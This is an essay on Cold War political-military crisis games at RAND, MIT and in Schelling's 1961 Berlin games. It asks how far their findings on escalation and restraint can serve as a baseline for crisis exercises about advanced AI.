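# Cold War political-military crisis games as a baseline for AI crisis exercises

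## What a political-military crisis game is

A political-military crisis game is an exercise in which people play governments in an imagined international crisis and choose what those governments say, threaten and do. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, created the format in the 1950s with two "Cold War Games". Emery (2021) tells their history in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*. Over the next three decades, American officials, officers and scholars used the format to play out confrontations with the Soviet Union, China and North Vietnam, and many of their records survive. Since about 2018, other organisers have run similar exercises on crises over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The older records are an obvious source of evidence about what players do in a crisis, but whether they are any guide to an AI crisis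 is harder to say and depends a good deal on how such a game works.

### One cycle of play

A political-military crisis game usually has two teams and a group of umpires called Control. Blue plays the players' own side, which in the Cold War games was nearly always the United States, and Red plays the adversary. Control decides the results of the teams' moves. It also plays everyone without a team, including allies, neutral countries and the intelligence services, and even decides the weather. The steps below follow *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985), by William Jones of RAND, who had worked on these games since the mid-1950s. The example crisis is fictional.

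Army officers have overthrown the government of Maren, an island republic. Blue leases a naval base there, and Red has sold the army most of its weapons. The new rulers have put troops around the base and asked Red for protection. Four hundred Blue civilians are stuck in the capital.

Control writes a scenario describing the opening situation, with a separate version for each team. The scenario is set some months in the future. Jones recommends between six months and two years, because players know too little about a more distant world. Each team also gets a fact book on the forces and other instruments available to it and its opponent. A good scenario has at least two apparent solutions, none of them painless. Players often protest that they would never have let matters get so far. Gamers call this "fighting the scenario", and Jones asks players to save it for the end.

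The teams go to separate rooms for three to four hours, and Control stops the game clock while they talk. Jones wants at least three or four people on a team and no more than about fifteen, including someone who knows military operations and someone who knows diplomacy. An observer from Control sits in the room but may not speak. Blue starts by asking Control for more information, and gets some of it. Two members want to reinforce the base at once, but a former ambassador thinks the new rulers would take that for an invasion. The team settles on an evacuation.

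Blue now writes its move, ordering two destroyers and an empty troopship to Maren to fetch the civilians. It adds a private message telling Red that the ships will leave once the civilians are aboard, and a contingent order that the garrison may fire back if anyone fires on the base. Blue cannot write that the evacuation succeeds, because Control decides the outcome of whatever the teams attempt. Red, which has seen none of Blue's move, sends an air-defence unit to the island by plane to protect the new government from a Blue air raid.

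Control receives both papers at the same time. The umpires have no formula for deciding what happens next, so they consult the regional and military experts in the room. They rule that the planes take one day and the ships three, move the game clock forward two days, and write each team a new situation paper containing only what its government would plausibly know. Blue reads that anti-aircraft missiles now stand on a hill above its base, while Red reads that two destroyers and a troopship are a day away. Red also receives Blue's reassuring message only now, because messages are delivered with the moves. Each team meant to protect someone, but each now has reason to think the other is preparing to fight.

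That cycle is called a move, and a typical game has three or four. Afterwards everybody meets for a critique, in which the game director goes through the moves in order, the team leaders explain how things had looked from their rooms, and Blue learns what the missiles were for. One of Jones's colleagues gave "therapy" as a reason for the session. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist who directed early games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in *Political Gaming* (1959) that practically everyone who had taken part thought the critique was perhaps the most valuable part of the exercise. The organisers may then write an after-action report, their own account of the game and its lessons.

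Real games are less tidy. *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes a game at MIT in September 1960, in which two teams of seven, mostly well-known diplomats and scholars, responded to a revolt against a pro-Western government in an underdeveloped country. The teams, Red and Blue, and the umpires, called Control, sent written messages over four moves in three days. The organisers wanted to study a military confrontation, but both teams kept steering away from one. So between the third and fourth moves the umpires jumped thirty days ahead and told both sides they faced an unacceptable loss of position unless they at least considered sending forces. The game ended in hostilities. One umpire maintained afterwards that Control had accelerated the crisis rather than invented it, which may be right. But the players had avoided a military confrontation for three moves, so somebody who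 knew only the ending would wrongly take this game as evidence that such revolts draw the superpowers into war.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes RAND games in which players could go from a political confrontation to limited war, with conventional or tactical nuclear weapons, and even to general war. A signal is an action or message meant to tell the adversary something about one's intentions. Blue left its troopship empty as a signal, though Red could hardly see that from a distance. A threshold, or firebreak, is a line that both sides can recognise, and both would treat crossing it as a change in the kind of conflict. The rules of the MIT game set one at the commitment of military forces, which Control fed into the game at once, while it held ordinary moves until the end of the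 period.

### Wargames, tabletop exercises and game theory

The rule-bound wargame is older than the crisis game. Its players state their moves in a fixed form, and Control calculates the outcome of the fighting from formulas prepared in advance. In a crisis game, which is usually free-form, players may propose any action in ordinary prose, and the umpires judge the outcome. If Maren had been a rule-bound game, its designer would have had to decide beforehand how much an approaching troopship alarms Red. RAND's experimenters tried to put numbers on political and economic factors but gave up early because, according to Bloomfield, they thought the result oversimplified the world.

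*Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) relays the criticism that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them, and the opposite complaint that players in rigid games normally cannot explore a branch the designer left out.

Many people loosely call all of this wargaming. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, quotes a recent academic definition that requires a wargame to have human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes with consequences for the players. A crisis game meets all four criteria. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the three political scientists who wrote that definition, now runs a wargaming archive at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. She told the interviewer Jonathan Movroydis that once old games began to arrive there, the definition turned out not to match what people had historically meant by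 "wargame".

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of a scenario, often with one team and a script that does not change with the participants' decisions. It costs less and can expose gaps in a plan, but it lacks an independent opponent. Although Jones accepted one-team games for some purposes, he thought that Control's double role as enemy and judge could make its moves much less relevant to the real problem. He also warned that a team may choose differently if it knows that it has only one move and will never face the consequences. A tabletop exercise may therefore show something about how officials respond to bad news, but it is poor evidence of how two governments provoke or misread each other.

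Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and it involves no role-play. A theorist studying Maren would list each side's options, put a value on every outcome, and calculate what players who consistently pursue those values would do. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) treat the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 this way, and the numbers from their model suggest that it came very close to the brink. RAND pursued both game theory and role-play gaming from the 1950s, as its brochure *A focus on gaming for research* recounts. Bloomfield considered pure game theory only partly relevant to political games, and possibly misleading.

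### What a game can yield, and what it cannot

A model contains only the options its author thought of. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on both game theory and crisis games, based his case for gaming on this limit in a 1987 essay. *Thomas Schelling: A Person Cannot Draw Up a List...* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes the essay at length. He argued that no analyst, however rigorous, can list the things that would never occur to them. In a game, Red's ideas come from other people, who have their own picture of the situation and are trying to get their way. RAND traces the idea of the "hotline" between Washington and Moscow to a 1961 game. Games can also surprise Control. In 1958 some MIT students played a revolt of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria, and the umpires doubted that the move was plausible, but the revolt then took place.

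Games also produce misreadings, which come out in the critique while everyone still remembers what they were thinking. Bloomfield counted the misunderstandings between the teams among the most intriguing results of the 1960 game, and one player remarked on how long a team can follow a strategy that its enemy does not understand. But everything a team knows about the crisis comes from Control, so a clumsy situation paper can cause a misreading that is only an artifact of the game. Jones wanted analysts to record Control's intentions as well as the players' perceptions. The invented crisis has a similar flaw. Red distrusts the ships partly because the move schedule delayed Blue's explanation by two days, when a real government could have given it by telephone.

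The third thing is the reasons players give as they decide. Older records of these are often better than recent ones. Schneider says that organisers in the 1960s had stenographers take verbatim notes, whereas most later reports are polished summaries, often written for a sponsor. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964), on a Pentagon game about Vietnam, includes the scenario, the teams' messages and the critique. Such material lets a reader see how the players reached a decision instead of guessing from the result.

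Crisis games do not yield probabilities, even when repeated. If ten groups play Maren and six end up shooting, it does not follow that such a crisis has a 60 percent chance of ending in war. The ten groups share a handful of umpires, and Jones tells umpires to choose developments that are plausible and serve the purpose of the study, which need not be the most likely ones. He even advises against drawing lots when the odds can be calculated. The players are not the leaders they represent, and if the same people play again, they have learned from the last round. The coup was a premise, so the games do not show how often coups happen. Averch and Lavin state that their games "do not serve predictive purposes" and treat them as a source of hypotheses to test by other methods.

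Some games have anticipated real events strikingly well. Bloomfield mentions a 1956 RAND game in which the Soviet Union withdrew small contingents from Germany and the NATO allies quarrelled over using force against Egypt, and newspapers soon reported both. Such cases prove little without a count of the forecasts that failed. They may even do harm if playing a scenario makes it feel more probable than the ones nobody played, as the critic Robert Levine argued in objections summarised by the gaming blog A Horse of Peas (2007).

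Tecott, who teaches at the US Naval War College, thinks scholars can be too modest about what games can predict. In Tecott's view, a game that helps explain why players act as they do should also help predict what similar people would be likely to do, and researchers could run the same game many times with one factor changed. Schneider's group has done something close to this, with 580 players in about 115 teams over three years. The argument is a good one for the effect of a single factor on players, but it doesn't apply to most Cold War games, which were not rerun in this way. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) still described changing key variables and rerunning a game as not typical of the tradition.

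### The Cold War games as a baseline

Using the Cold War games as a baseline for AI crises means taking a finding from them, working out which conditions produced it, and applying it only if those conditions also hold in an AI crisis. Tecott raises a milder form of this concern about all gaming, that an insight from one imagined path to war may not apply to another.

For comparison with AI crisis exercises, the players' reasons matter more than the outcome. Suppose Blue decides not to bomb the missiles above its base. That restraint would carry over to an AI crisis if the team held back because civilians were still in the capital. It might not if the team feared nuclear retaliation, since that reason depends on having a rival who can retaliate.

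Five conditions need testing: visible capabilities, known attackers, recognisable thresholds, mutual vulnerability, and time to decide. Most were assumptions of the usual Cold War game, and some were part of its format.

Teams knew roughly what forces the other side had from the fact book, but they had to guess at its intentions. An AI crisis would be different if a government could not tell how advanced a rival's project was. Teams also normally knew who had attacked them, because the game had only two sides. The format does not require this, since Control can report an explosion without saying who caused it. Players then have to work out who carried out the attack, which is called attribution, and a finding about how teams retaliate may no longer hold.

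Thresholds came partly from the rules, as at MIT, and partly from the players, who all knew that the first use of a nuclear weapon would change the kind of war they were in. It is not obvious which event in the development of an AI system both sides would see as a comparable change. Mutual vulnerability means that each side can do the other unacceptable damage even after being struck first. It grew gradually with the Soviet arsenal, so even within the Cold War, a game from the mid-1950s and one from 1983 are not fully comparable. Where players held back because no first strike could have saved them, the finding carries over to AI only if AI has some counterpart to mutual vulnerability.

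The games' procedure gave players time to decide, which makes this condition the easiest to overlook. Jones's teams wrote their moves in a hurry, but the crisis paused while they wrote, and half a working day for one decision is more than some real emergencies would allow. The pause may account for part of the restraint in the old games.

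## RAND's two Cold War games of the 1950s

RAND produced two Cold War games within about two years. Players started nuclear wars more than once in the mathematicians' version, but nobody used a nuclear weapon in four rounds of the social scientists' version. Because both games came from the same institution at nearly the same time, they look like a natural experiment on what makes players hold back. John Emery, who teaches international security at the University of Oklahoma, treats them that way in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, which draws on RAND's archives.

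Neither group was the first to put politics into a war game. Bloomfield mentions yearly German games in the early 1930s, begun on the initiative of the future general Erich von Manstein, in which officers played alongside politicians, businessmen, arms manufacturers and the propaganda ministry. One game was about dealing with Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations. In the summer of 1941 the Japanese gamed their coming attack on the United States, and Bloomfield had heard that the players foresaw some later American proposals with great accuracy. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), by Goldhamer and Speier, two of RAND's social scientists, cites Manstein's memoirs, but those came out only in 1958, after RAND's games were over. Emery follows the historian Daniel Bessner in tracing the social scientists' idea to the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who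 had taught Hans Speier at Heidelberg and thought that immersion gave students political empathy.

### The mathematicians' game

RAND's mathematics division hoped to build a game for testing real Cold War strategies. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, reasoned that if the American player followed a set strategy and the other players reacted much as real countries would, the outcome should predict what the strategy would lead to. The game needed fixed rules so that it could be repeated and strategies could be compared. Helmer wanted political experts to help set up the model and supply its data, but not to use their intuition once play began. He described the player as "something like an analogue computer", which receives stimuli and returns decisions. His colleague Robert Specht worried that a realistic game soon became too complicated to replicate, so any replicable game would be too simple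 to be realistic.

The players managed nineteen countries between them, and each player represented a "power focus" instead of a single state. The countries had rudimentary economies of five commodities. Players could trade, make alliances and try to gain control of countries, or use underground organisations to sabotage armies, call strikes and overthrow governments. They could also acquire foreign bases, move forces and fight with conventional or atomic weapons. The main game took two weeks. Players used a pegboard with chips and pegs, and everyone could see everyone else's board. The RAND laboratory that hosted the game objected that this turned it into "just a game" and left the referees no control over who knew what.

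The rules gave a hydrogen-bomb attack fixed effects, which Emery reprints from a 1955 document:

| Attack | Capital lost | Population lost | Military lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: nobody has hit the attacker earlier that year, or the target the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Level 2: otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Level 3: all cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

A quarter of the target's effective population also went into emergency service the following year. If a country suffered several attacks in one year, only the worst counted. The table gives no further detail on the levels, but its first two rows show how an exchange worked. If two equal countries have been at peace and one bombs the other, the victim loses half its capital and 30 percent of its population. If the victim strikes back in the same year, it destroys only 30 percent of the first country's capital and 15 percent of its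 population, because it has already been hit. Striking first was therefore an advantage, and a country could keep playing after a hydrogen-bomb attack.

Minutes from May 1954 describe an early version of the game in which the United States and the Soviet Union began with hydrogen bombings and a third player, "a synthetic Middle East", then occupied both. The final round covered about two years of game time and ended with the outbreak of atomic war. RAND recorded the whole two-week game, but Emery found no machine there that could play the 1954 recordings, so what the players were thinking remains unknown.

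The social scientists loudly rejected the game as unrealistic. Helmer answered that it was never meant to be realistic in detail. The only political scientist among the players complained that it left no room for real political action, but Helmer pointed out that the players had been threatening, bribing and subverting each other throughout. He still hoped that a game with several players could become the core of a mathematical model of international politics, and RAND's gaming moved towards computers. So only the social scientists gave up numbers early, although Bloomfield said this of RAND's experimenters in general.

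### The social scientists' game

Speier was the founding director of RAND's Social Science Division, according to a roundtable on Bessner's biography of him at the scholarly forum ISSF. He built the rival game with Herbert Goldhamer, Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt, and they defiantly gave it the same name as Helmer's. Helmer had limited judgment to the design stage, but Speier's group wanted players and referees to use it in every move.

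Players acted as a country's top executive. According to Goldhamer and Speier, all of them had spent time in the country they represented and knew many members of its ruling groups. The referee chose a government to open the round. Its team handed in a written, dated move and named the governments that could know about it. The referee could ask why the team chose the move and what it expected to happen. He then checked whether a real executive would be free to make it, and the team could argue the point. After he recorded the move, the other teams told him roughly what they wanted to do, and he decided who went next. A team that preferred to pass might have to explain why.

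Moves were secret, but referees could leak all or part of a move or spread misinformation about it. They could also return to an earlier date and try a different move from there. A separate Committee on Nature supplied events that no government controls, such as famines, riots, new technology and the deaths of important people. There was no table of losses. If a team did something drastic, the referees had to work out how foreign governments and publics would react.

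The group played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two, in early 1955, were short and served mainly to test the design. The third took four weeks that summer, with a dozen RAND staff spending about half their time on it. In the fourth, thirteen people, including three senior foreign service officers from the State Department, played almost full-time for a month. Goldhamer wanted a slow game because he valued discussing each move more than making many moves.

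In Emery's account, the Soviet team modernised its forces but pursued a "peaceful" foreign policy and avoided sensationally aggressive moves. This divided the Western alliance, whose European members didn't want to spend heavily on defence until they were convinced that the weapons and tactics made sense. Players also became more aware of how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill. The French team kept changing its government and its commitments, which exasperated the Americans much as real French governments did. The allies' talks led to an analysis of the terms on which the United States might share nuclear weapons with Europe, and the organisers considered this analysis one of the game's more useful products.

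### Why did one game go nuclear and not the other?

Emery attributes the difference to realism. The social scientists' game was lifelike enough for players to feel the weight of their decisions, and this engaged their moral intuitions, although nobody in either game is on record as making a moral argument. The mathematicians' players dealt in percentages and could launch hydrogen bombs casually. Emery's best evidence comes from W. P. Davison, a RAND colleague of the social scientists, who wrote in 1958 that participants acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in their publications and criticised Western leaders as timid became just as cautious as those leaders once they had to decide.

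The social scientists may have shown restraint simply because they didn't want their own side destroyed. Emery concedes that self-interest explains their restraint at least as plausibly as ethics does, but he replies that it should then have restrained the players in the mathematicians' game too.

But this reply works only if nuclear war was equally bad for the players in both games, and it probably wasn't. Going by the 1955 table, a selfish player in the mathematicians' game had some reason to strike first, whereas the same player in the social scientists' game had no table to consult and could easily imagine losing everything. In Emery's favour, the final round of the mathematicians' game also ended in atomic war, even though the Middle Eastern player's easy victory suggests that bombing was a poor strategy even under their rules. However, the opening with hydrogen bombs dates from 1954,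 and those players may not have been using the figures in the 1955 table.

Another problem is that every team in the social scientists' game except the American one had to do what it thought its real government would do. If the three Soviet specialists believed that Moscow would not start a nuclear war, they were not supposed to start one, so their restraint reflected what they believed about the Soviet Union in 1956. It also meant that the Americans faced a patient opponent. Neither of the episodes Emery describes forced a team to choose between using nuclear weapons and suffering a serious defeat, so it is hard to know how firm the restraint was.

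The players were not comparable either. Goldsen and Hunt played on the American team in a game they had helped design. Paul Kecskemeti, who had drafted its rules with Andrew Marshall, played for Western Europe, while Speier and Marshall were referees. They thought political judgment mattered and had good reason to take their own game seriously. The mathematicians' players may have been less committed to theirs, or may have been pushing the rules to see where they would fail, a possibility Emery also mentions.

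The two games had too few rounds and differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate realism as the cause. There is no sign that anyone at RAND reran either game with only one change, such as hiding the boards in the mathematicians' version.

Davison's observation is better evidence than the contrast between the games because it concerns the same people, who were more cautious as players than they had been as authors. But it comes from a colleague rather than a neutral observer, and it concerns caution in general, not just caution about nuclear weapons. It also doesn't show whether the players were cautious out of fear or conscience. Organisers of an AI exercise can copy an immersive setting, but perhaps not the fear of a hydrogen bomb. Twenty-six later games provide more material on players' motives.

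### What the designers thought they had

In 1959, Goldhamer and Speier claimed that their method educated the players, made it possible to test a strategy before real events did, and revealed problems for further research. They were modest about their progress and listed variants in form and content that a thorough exploration should try.

The educational claim has the most support. Goldhamer and Speier thought that players gained new insight into the pressures and moral difficulties of making foreign policy, though they attributed this partly to how earnestly these particular people had played. Others saw the same thing in students. Davison describes a staunch Democrat who played the United States in a game at MIT and said afterwards that he sympathised for the first time with John Foster Dulles, the Republican Secretary of State. Bloomfield gave the Secretary's role to a strongly anti-American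 foreign student, who came out of it chastened and grudgingly admiring, but transferred his antagonism to Bloomfield. Such stories show that playing an official makes people more sympathetic to officials, but not that it makes them better judges of policy.

A much bolder claim is that the game could test strategies. The designers allowed for this by letting the American team try whatever strategy it judged best, regardless of domestic politics or any administration's policy. But in his 1954 plan, Goldhamer had said that he was not aiming for a game that could test strategies effectively and fairly quickly. Goldsen, who assessed the fourth round, added that it is far from clear how to score the position in which a game stops, because history is full of ruinous victories and of defeats that proved beneficial. Thirteen people also worked for a month to produce only one course of events, which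 might expose a weakness in a strategy but couldn't show that it was better than another.

### From RAND to MIT

The social scientists remained on the fringes of RAND, where mathematical models of deterrence came to dominate, but they were good at promoting their game elsewhere. Speier presented it to a Social Science Research Council seminar in 1956 and at West Point in 1959. Goldhamer lectured on it at the Army War College, and Goldsen promoted it at Yale and Princeton. One of the State Department's players was so impressed that by 1958 the department was considering using it to train diplomats. RAND later played crises in Europe, and recent AI exercises take their basic format from the same tradition.

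Davison took the game to MIT, where he directed one as a visiting professor and Bloomfield came across it. MIT dates its war-gaming work from these years. With Kecskemeti's help, Bloomfield ran a game at Endicott House in the autumn of 1958 about a coup against Poland's communist government. Ten teams of senior scholars and officials played for three days, rather than a month as at RAND. Because the organisers expected the crisis to go to the United Nations, some teams represented whole groups of African, Asian and Latin American countries. Players acting as foreign ministers went in and out of each other's offices, conducting several negotiations at once, faster than any real diplomat could have.

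Bloomfield had thought that a problem like Poland might end a game in its first five minutes if one side had no real alternative to committing its strategic forces. He concluded from Endicott House that such a crisis need not lead to hostilities, as long as the teams faithfully try to do what their governments would probably do. This explanation is less dramatic than Emery's because it attributes restraint more to the players' instructions, and their belief that real governments would be careful, than to anything they felt during the game.

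## Schelling's Berlin games and the dispute over what a game can prove

Players at RAND and Endicott House may have shown restraint because they were told to act as real governments would. In 1961, during a real crisis over Berlin, Thomas Schelling ran two games about the city without that instruction. His players were officials from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon.

Jones credits Schelling with developing the free-form game at RAND in the mid-1950s, because RAND's war games left out politics and its political games left out military forces. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University who has searched the archives for records of these games, said on a Berkeley Risk and Security Lab podcast that Schelling also wanted to test his own theories. Schelling thought governments could use military moves to bargain, so he wanted to know whether the team in the other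 room understood a move the way the team making it intended.

### The games of September 1961

West Berlin was an outpost inside East Germany with American, British and French garrisons, which the Soviet Union had been trying to remove since 1958. On 13 August 1961 East Germany began to seal off the western half of the city. Nine days later, *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (Nitze, 1961) invited officials to spend a weekend playing out what might come next. Paul Nitze, the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs, feared that people would misinterpret the game if they heard of it, even inside the government, so he gave it the cover title "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning".

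The first game ran from 8 to 11 September, with four moves and about four players on each team, according to the Hoover Institution's catalogue entry for its papers, *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961). The second ran from 29 September to 1 October at Camp David. Nitze had invited McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, his deputy Walt Rostow, and Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State. *The Art of War(games)* (Breeze, 2025) names eleven participants from the archive, and none of these three is among them. The best known of the eleven are Carl Kaysen and Henry Kissinger, who worked for the White House, and John McNaughton of the Pentagon. Kaysen told President Kennedy on 22 September that the first game's greatest weakness was that no one from the highest positions in government took part. He thought its greatest value was that it had stimulated the participants' imagination about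 Berlin.

Under Nitze's plan, each team wrote a strategy instead of a single move. The strategy covered what the team would do at once and later, what it expected from the adversary, and how it would respond in each case. For example, Blue might write that a convoy would push past East German police but halt if it met Soviet troops. Control then worked out where the two strategies together would lead by some later date, and the teams started again from there. After four rounds, the teams exchanged all their papers. Before meeting for the critique, Red, Blue and Control separately judged how the crisis would probably have ended.

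The plan told the teams to find the best strategy consistent with their side's objectives. It said the game explored what each side could do, "not what they would do". Red's players therefore didn't have to be cautious merely because they thought Moscow was.

In the scenario, the Soviets blockaded West Berlin and East Berlin rose in revolt. Blue wanted to keep the access routes open and support the revolt, while Red wanted to close the routes and crush it. Breeze reports that by the end the two sides were in intense conventional fighting and had begun negotiations, but neither had used nuclear weapons. Breeze doesn't distinguish between the two weekends, so which one ended this way is uncertain. It may have been both, since one of the documents Breeze cites for substantial fighting is a memo dated 2 October, the day after the Camp David game.

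Pauly says Schelling disliked telling players in advance when a game would end, because they might feel free to use nuclear weapons in the last round. Yet Nitze's invitees could read in the plan that play would stop after the fourth session. If they remembered this, it may have made the fighting heavier. It also makes the absence of nuclear use a little more impressive.

### What Schelling concluded

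Schelling had expected it to be easy to write scenarios that would take players to the brink of nuclear war. In GBH Openvault's *Interview with Thomas Schelling, 1986* (1986), he recalled that the organisers of his first such game had wanted to study the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, because they assumed the war would quickly move there. But over many games, nothing much ever happened at that headquarters, and players who got into wars rarely came close to using nuclear weapons.

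Schelling gave several reasons. Players regarded nuclear weapons as different from all others. They also felt strongly that American and Soviet soldiers should never shoot at each other, so Red preferred to send East German troops. Control fed the teams false information about each other to provoke more aggressive moves, but this rarely worked. Schelling thought senior American officials were too cautious to do anything in a game that they would consider reckless in real life, and that they expected the Soviets to behave much the same way.

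His claim that such people couldn't be "the least bit reckless" is hard to reconcile with the 1961 papers, in which American and Soviet forces end up fighting each other. He was recalling a series of games 25 years later, and he may have been thinking mainly of nuclear weapons. Together, the interview and the papers suggest that players firmly resisted using nuclear weapons but could, under enough pressure, accept combat between the superpowers.

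The belief in Soviet caution also weakens the advantage of the new instruction, which freed Red from having to predict what Moscow would do. Americans played Red, and Blue's players made their choices expecting a careful opponent. Nobody in the room had grown up in the Soviet system or answered to its leaders. The games are better evidence about American officials than about how two hostile governments would interact. Schelling hoped they showed that real escalation is hard to start, but he was surer of what they showed about high-ranking Americans in the 1960s.

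Players did take one kind of risk. They looked for a position that left the next dangerous step to the other side, and counted on the other side not to take it. Speed mattered more than size. Schelling found that a platoon could achieve a good deal within twenty-four hours, but a team that had no platoon ready needed a company, and after seventy-two hours even a company was not enough.

Signalling went less well. Both teams at Camp David were trying to communicate through acts of force, and according to Breeze, Schelling acknowledged in his comments on the game that this was extremely hard. When an attack is meant as a limited warning, the other side can see what was destroyed, but not where the attacker intends to stop. Nitze's plan had listed this among the problems the game was meant to examine, along with the reverse problem of reading the enemy's intentions from its behaviour.

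Schelling also described a later game that Americans, British, French and Germans played together. Their governments had agreed that a crisis would pass through three stages and had decided in advance what to do in each. The game was meant to test whether this planning helped. After two and a half days, everybody agreed that the planning had mainly changed what the allies argued about. They argued about which stage they were in instead of what to do next, and used the same arguments as before. The agreed thresholds had not settled anything, because the allies still had to decide whether events had crossed them.

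### Comparing the games with Berlin and Cuba

In the real Berlin crisis, American and Soviet troops never fought. Their tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie on 27 and 28 October 1961, after incidents between American officials and East German border police, and then withdrew. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and historian of the period, told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that the turning point had come in August, when Moscow decided to build the wall. The wall stopped trained people from leaving East Germany, and the Soviet Union in effect settled for that even though the West stayed in Berlin.

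The games were more violent than the crisis, but it would be unfair to call them wrong for that reason, because Nitze's plan required a scenario in which a military step was imminent or already under way. The revolt and the blockade never happened, so anyone who treated the games' ending as a forecast would have been badly misled.

The types of move are easier to compare. In August, Kennedy had sent troops down the Autobahn to West Berlin with orders, as Schelling told it, to keep moving, remove any obstacles and fire if fired upon. Players in the games made similar moves. But the convoy came before the games, so the players may have copied it.

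The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 makes a better test because it came a year after the games. Kennedy's blockade followed the same logic as the players' favourite moves, leaving the Soviets to decide whether their ships would try to break through. During the crisis McNaughton remarked that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, takes the remark from Pauly's work and considers it perhaps the best illustration of the games' realism. Ludvik puts the games only a few months before the crisis, but the Berlin games were a year earlier.

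McNaughton is a good witness in one respect, because he had taken part in a Berlin game and was now watching a real crisis from inside the Pentagon. But it's unclear from his remark what he found realistic. He may have meant the choices, the uncertainty, or just the atmosphere of a small group arguing in a room. We also can't tell from it whether he would have predicted Kennedy's decisions from the way people had played.

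Breeze goes further, writing that there is "no doubt" that the Berlin game influenced how Kennedy's team managed the Cuban crisis. Breeze's evidence is that both groups wanted to avoid nuclear war, keep violence limited and communicate through military force. Kennedy had reason to want all of that without a game. Showing influence would require something like a record of an official in October 1962 arguing from what had happened in the game.

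The players' assumption about the Soviets looks fairly sound. In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a study for RAND, Brodie read the Berlin crises as evidence that the Soviets were reluctant to push too hard, and Cuba as a case of Moscow backing down quickly when the United States stood firm. If Brodie was right, Red's caution was realistic, even though it came from American players.

After 1962, resemblance between games and real crises becomes harder to interpret. Jacquelyn Schneider says in the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play* that players in later games often referred to what they had learned from Cuba. The Pentagon's review of its 1962 games, *SIGMA I-62 Reflections on the JCS-ISA Cold War Games of 1962*, includes a step-by-step reconstruction of the crisis in the form of a game. If players behave like Kennedy's advisers because they have studied them, the match is weak evidence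 that games predict behaviour. The same caution applies to comparing RAND's tit-for-tat play with Cuba, but less to comparing the SIGMA games' forecasts with the war in Vietnam.

### Did a game produce the hotline?

RAND gives no source for its claim that the Washington–Moscow hotline came out of a 1961 game, and the idea is older than the game. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) notes that it was raised, without success, as early as 1958. According to *High-Stakes Hotline* (Clavin 2025), the magazine editor Jess Gorkin pressed it on both candidates in the 1960 presidential election and on the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Schelling was an early advocate himself, but he credited the novel *Red Alert* with making the superpowers more aware of what direct communication could do.

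The Cuban missile crisis finally led the two governments to set up the line. During the crisis, official diplomatic messages typically took six hours to deliver, and Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first settlement offer. A tougher message arrived before the Americans had drafted a reply. The United States proposed a direct link in December 1962, and the two governments signed the agreement the following June. The designers used teleprinters instead of the red telephone in RAND's brochure because they worried that people might misinterpret speech.

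A game may still have persuaded some officials that the idea was worth pursuing. This is plausible, since the players at Camp David had just seen how hard it is to convey intentions by using troops, but it is a much smaller claim than RAND's. The delays in Cuba also make the games' practice of holding messages until the end of a move look less artificial.

### Levine, Schelling and Jones

In 1964 Robert Levine, Schelling and Jones argued about the value of crisis games in drafts they circulated through RAND's internal mail. Levine was the critic, although he had played in some of RAND's games. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a post on A Horse of Peas, calls Schelling's defence of the games fascinating. Levine thought the issues were still relevant a generation later, and Levine, Schelling and Jones (1991) made the exchange public in the 39-page *Crisis games 27 years later*.

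Levine's worry that a scenario feels more probable once people have played it applies with some force to the Berlin games. Kaysen wrote to the President about the first game within two weeks. The organisers had seen the danger. Nitze's plan said that a game could neither predict outcomes nor test policies, that a single experience "could not prove much", and that players would have to agree not to take the course of events too seriously. But agreeing to this doesn't stop people from being impressed by a vivid weekend of play. McNaughton still had the games in mind during the Cuban crisis, which supports Levine's point about vividness as well as Schelling's about realism.

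The objection does little to weaken Schelling's own argument for gaming, which is that opponents think of moves an analyst would miss. If Red does something that Blue had never considered, Blue learns from that one game that the move exists, regardless of how probable the scenario was. A single clear case of a misunderstood signal also proves that capable people can misunderstand it.

One game is not enough to support a claim about what players usually do, such as Schelling's conclusion that escalation is hard to start. He had experience of many games when he said this, which strengthens the conclusion, but those games had similar players, scenarios and organisers. A critic could accept his whole defence of gaming and still reject that conclusion.

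Writing in 1985, Jones stood somewhere between the two. He wrote that free-form games reveal little about how staffs should be organised in a crisis, since a few people in a room can't reproduce all the offices that would be at work. He also thought a game reflects its designer's view of the problem to an unusual degree. But he believed analysts could test a proposed measure in several games to see whether it survives. This adds usefully to Schelling's case. If allies in one game after another argue about which stage of a crisis they are in, there is good reason to distrust a plan built on stages, even though nobody can say how often such a crisis will occur.

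Jones's weakest argument is that games must be useful because people have kept using them for thirty years. Officials may keep using them for other reasons, and Jones himself mentions RAND colleagues who avoided gaming because they distrusted its "seemingly chaotic processes and nebulous products."

### Old games as research data

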